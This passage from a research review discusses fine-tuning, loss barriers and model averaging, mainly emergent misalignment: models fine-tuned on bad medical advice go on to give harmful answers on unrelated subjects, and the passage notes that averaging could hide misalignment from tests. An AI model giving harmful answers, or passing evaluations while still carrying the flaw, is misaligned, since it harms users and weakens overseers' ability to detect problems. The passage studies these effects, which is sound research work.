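After ordinary fine-tuning at a medium or low learning rate, the networks did well on images without boxes but still relied on the box when an image had one. On images with boxes, there was usually no loss barrier between these networks and the original. This makes them the kind of networks people can average, and because they all rely on the box, their average probably would too.

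Lubana and colleagues' connectivity-based method deliberately raises the loss on the line between the corrected network and the original. It also pushes the network to compute similar features with and without the box, and both parts were necessary. The method nearly eliminated reliance on the box here but worked less well on CIFAR-100. Because it puts a loss barrier between the corrected network and the original, the two can't be averaged.

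The boxes are artificial and very easy to learn. Cues in ordinary photographs are often less clear-cut, so fine-tuning might weaken them more.

### Broad and narrow misalignment

In the example with $u$ and $v$, the good and bad solutions are equally flat. In real models, either one can be flatter.

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmful examples from one narrow field can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) investigated why models learn to do this when the training examples require harmful answers only in the narrow field.

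Researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. To get a narrowly misaligned model, they added a penalty for changing the model's answers in other fields. This model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions. In both cases, they trained only a small addition to one layer, which was either a vector added to the layer's output or one of two sizes of low-rank adapter (a compact change to a weight matrix).

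To compare how stable the two solutions were, they replaced each trained addition $x$ with

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}\,x + \epsilon y,$$

where $y$ is random noise perpendicular to $x$. With all three kinds of addition, the loss on the bad medical advice rose more slowly for the broad solution. The broad solution also reached a lower loss with a smaller change to the model. When Turner and colleagues removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned into the broad one.

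By this measure, the model that gives harmful answers on every subject is the flatter of the two, so someone who chose between them by flatness would pick the worse-behaved model.

However, the test reflects more than curvature. The noise presumably scales with the size of the addition, and the narrow solutions typically needed larger additions. If the narrow addition is 1.5 times as long, the same $\epsilon$ moves it 1.5 times as far, which would raise a quadratic loss 2.25 times as much even with equal curvature. The narrow solution also isn't a minimum of the loss on medical advice, since training moves away from it once the penalty is removed.

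In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggests why the broad solution fits the training data better. A narrowly misaligned model has to recognise medical questions before it gives bad advice, and the loss is very high when it misses one. Suppose it gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 on 95% of medical questions but only 0.001 on the rest. Its average loss is then 0.45. A broadly misaligned model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36, although the average probability it gives the bad answer is lower. The researchers hadn't yet tested this explanation.

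*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also found a conflict between training loss and behaviour. It tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one type of data, and none improved broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

Other work has found emergent misalignment to be less stable than it seemed. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), narrow fine-tuning produced broad misalignment, but the effect was very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in answer length. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that the standard test gives substantially different results when its questions are longer. These results don't contradict the noise experiment, because a solution can withstand noise in its weights and still be fragile when the training data change.

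None of these experiments averaged the misaligned models. If several models fine-tuned on the bad advice all become broadly misaligned, their average is probably misaligned too. Averaging them with the original chat model might dilute the misalignment, but a good test result wouldn't prove that it was gone. When Turner and colleagues used a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but started giving them once the researchers scaled up the change from fine-tuning. Averaging with the original model scales that change down, so the averaged model could pass the test with the flaw still in its weights.
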